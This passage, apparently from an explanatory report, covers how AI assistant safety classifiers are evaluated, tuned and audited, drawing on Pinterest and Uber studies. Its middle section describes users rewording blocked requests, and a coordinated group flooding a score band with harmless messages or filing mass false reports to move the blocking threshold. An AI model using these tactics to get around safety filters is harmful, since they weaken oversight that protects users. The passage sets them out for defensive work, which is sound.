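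For disputed items, many teams take a majority vote and treat the result as the truth. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends scoring the classifier against each reviewer separately and averaging the scores. Suppose two reviewers call a message harmless and one calls it harmful. A classifier that flags it gets no credit under a majority vote, but a third of a point under the average. Averaging suits questions on which reasonable people differ. When a written policy is supposed to have one right answer, the paper finds no theoretically justified best way to use the reviewers' labels. A company may do better to have the people who wrote the policy settle the case and clarify the wording.

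### When users react to a block

After a block, a user may reword the request, split it up or give up, so the incident log depends partly on the classifier's blocking threshold. Ray (2026) studies this problem for agents that use tools in *What Can Be Enforced?*. When blocking changes what happens next, scores from a fixed set of examples may not show the real trade-off between missed harm and wrongful blocks.

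After replaying stored cases, a team might conclude that a lower threshold would stop 100 more people from getting harmful answers. If 40 of those people reword their requests and 15 succeed, the lower threshold stops only 85. Harmless users can distort the log too, since a student who rewords a homework question five times can leave five false positives.

Reviewers should treat repeated attempts as one case and record how it ended. To measure the effect of a new threshold, the company can apply it to randomly chosen accounts and compare the outcomes of their cases with those from all other accounts.

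### When a group tries to move the threshold

In the trial at Ruth's company, 80 of the 4,000 cases in the bottom band (2 per cent) were harmful. That rate was high enough to justify blocking the band when the cut-off was 1.6 per cent.

Suppose a group floods the system with 2,000 harmless messages that score in this band. The harmful share drops to 80 out of 6,000, or 1.3 per cent, so under the formula the company should stop blocking, even though the number of harmful messages hasn't changed. A campaign can also push the company toward more blocking if hundreds of people report harmless chats about a political topic and the company treats each report as a confirmed harm.

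Limiting how much each source can contribute makes both tactics harder. If the 2,000 messages came from 50 accounts and the company counted at most five from each, the share would be 80 out of 4,250, or 1.9 per cent, and the band would stay blocked. Accounts with near-identical messages should count as one source. Reports should only open cases, and reviewers should decide which reports are real.

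### When past blocks shape the next classifier

A company that retrains its classifier on reviewed cases passes the old classifier's blind spots to the new one. Blocking a request before the model answers also removes evidence, because reviewers can judge only the request and never learn whether the answer would have been dangerous.

Pinterest has studied this with a model that looks for low-quality content, a much less serious problem than violence. People review the items that the model passes to them, but they see the items it clears mainly through audits. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, compared several ways to retrain it, using six months of stored data. In one test, the half of the items with the lowest scores would skip review:

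- A model retrained on the old model's errors missed 72 per cent of the low-quality items.
- A model retrained on a random selection missed 16 per cent.

Mistakes were a distorted sample of the content the model would process next, so they were less useful for training than they might seem. In a longer test with monthly retraining, the best approach combined a representative sample with uncertain and recent items, within limits that kept the mix close to real traffic. Models trained this way missed 13.3 per cent on average, compared with 17.7 per cent for random selection. Pinterest hadn't yet used these retrained models on live traffic.

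For each label, Gao and colleagues store whether it came from a flag or an audit and how likely the audit was to choose that item. Ruth's safety event has no fields for this information, which the company would need before it could reweight its cases.

### When one severe case drives the change

After a severe incident, a company may lower its blocking threshold and then see no more incidents for a month. Suppose severe misses happen once every two months on average. About 61 per cent of months would have none, so a quiet month is likely even if the change did nothing. The company could wrongly credit the lower threshold and keep it, leaving thousands of people wrongfully blocked.

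An emergency change should therefore have an end date, after which the old threshold returns unless a replay shows that the new one catches more harm without flagging too much harmless content. In the meantime, the company can search for similar cases to find out how common the problem is.

A single find can also have too much influence in an audit. In the weighted audit above, one harmful exchange with a low score would count as 124 and lower the estimated recall from 63 to 54 per cent. Dobi and colleagues say that when an estimate moves sharply, Pinterest relabels the same sample and has experts check the most influential items before accepting that the change is real.

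### How Uber filters what it learns from users

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that combines several of these remedies. It protects customer-facing agents by checking each request and answer against lists of what the agent may and may not do. Engineers usually improve it by rewriting the lists rather than retraining the model that applies them.

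An observation from real traffic can't change the live rules directly:

1. A stronger AI model judges examples from live traffic without seeing what the guardrail decided.
2. People review the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree.
3. Uber splits the examples into one group for suggesting changes and another for testing them. Near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign stay together, and no single source can contribute too many.
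4. An automated tool drafts a change, which has to pass tests on the second group and then an independent human review.
5. The new rules go through a shadow deployment, then take effect for a limited share of traffic.

The sample of agreements in step 2 matters most for the selective labels problem, because a team that reviewed only the disagreements would never see a harmful request that both models missed.

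On Uber's own benchmark, one round of revisions to the list of permitted requests cut the share of unwanted messages that got through from 9.9 to 4.7 per cent, while wrongful blocks stayed at about 3.6 per cent. Results were similar on examples the engineers hadn't used for the revisions, so they hadn't just fitted the rules to the test.

However, most of the benchmark's messages came from an AI model or from templates, and the revisions were based on errors in the benchmark, not on observations from users. Pal and colleagues report wrongful blocks below 1 per cent and wrongful approvals below 2 per cent in production, but they don't give figures from before and after a rule change or compare the process with one without human review. The results therefore support revising the rules, but they don't show how much human review adds.

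### Reading chats that nobody flagged

The random audit also intrudes on users' privacy. Reviewers read 9,897 harmless exchanges to find three harmful ones, and some of the harmless ones could be about an illness, a divorce or a crime the user suffered. On an assistant with 10 million exchanges a day, a 1 per cent audit would cover about 100,000 of them and require 1,000 reviewers. Pinterest's audits mostly concern content that other people have already seen, so its example doesn't show whether a company should do the same with private chats.

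An AI labeller can reduce the intrusion. If it flags all three harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, a person reads about 13 chats instead of 9,900. But the estimate would leave out any harmful chats the labeller missed, so people still need to read a small random sample of the chats it didn't flag.

Uber samples the content it keeps to improve its rules, redacts or minimises it, restricts access to it and deletes it after a fixed period. Redaction can make labels less accurate. Without the name, the street and the earlier messages about court, a reviewer could easily misjudge Ruth's request. A company can keep the labels and weights after deleting the text, but nobody can then correct a label that turns out to be wrong.

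Retention rules also limit which customers' chats the provider can sample. If the provider discards a customer's text immediately or leaves it in the customer's own cloud, its reviewers cannot read those chats, and weighting the sample cannot correct for their absence. The recall estimate then covers only the remaining customers. The provider could ask the excluded customers' own staff to run the audit and send back only the counts.
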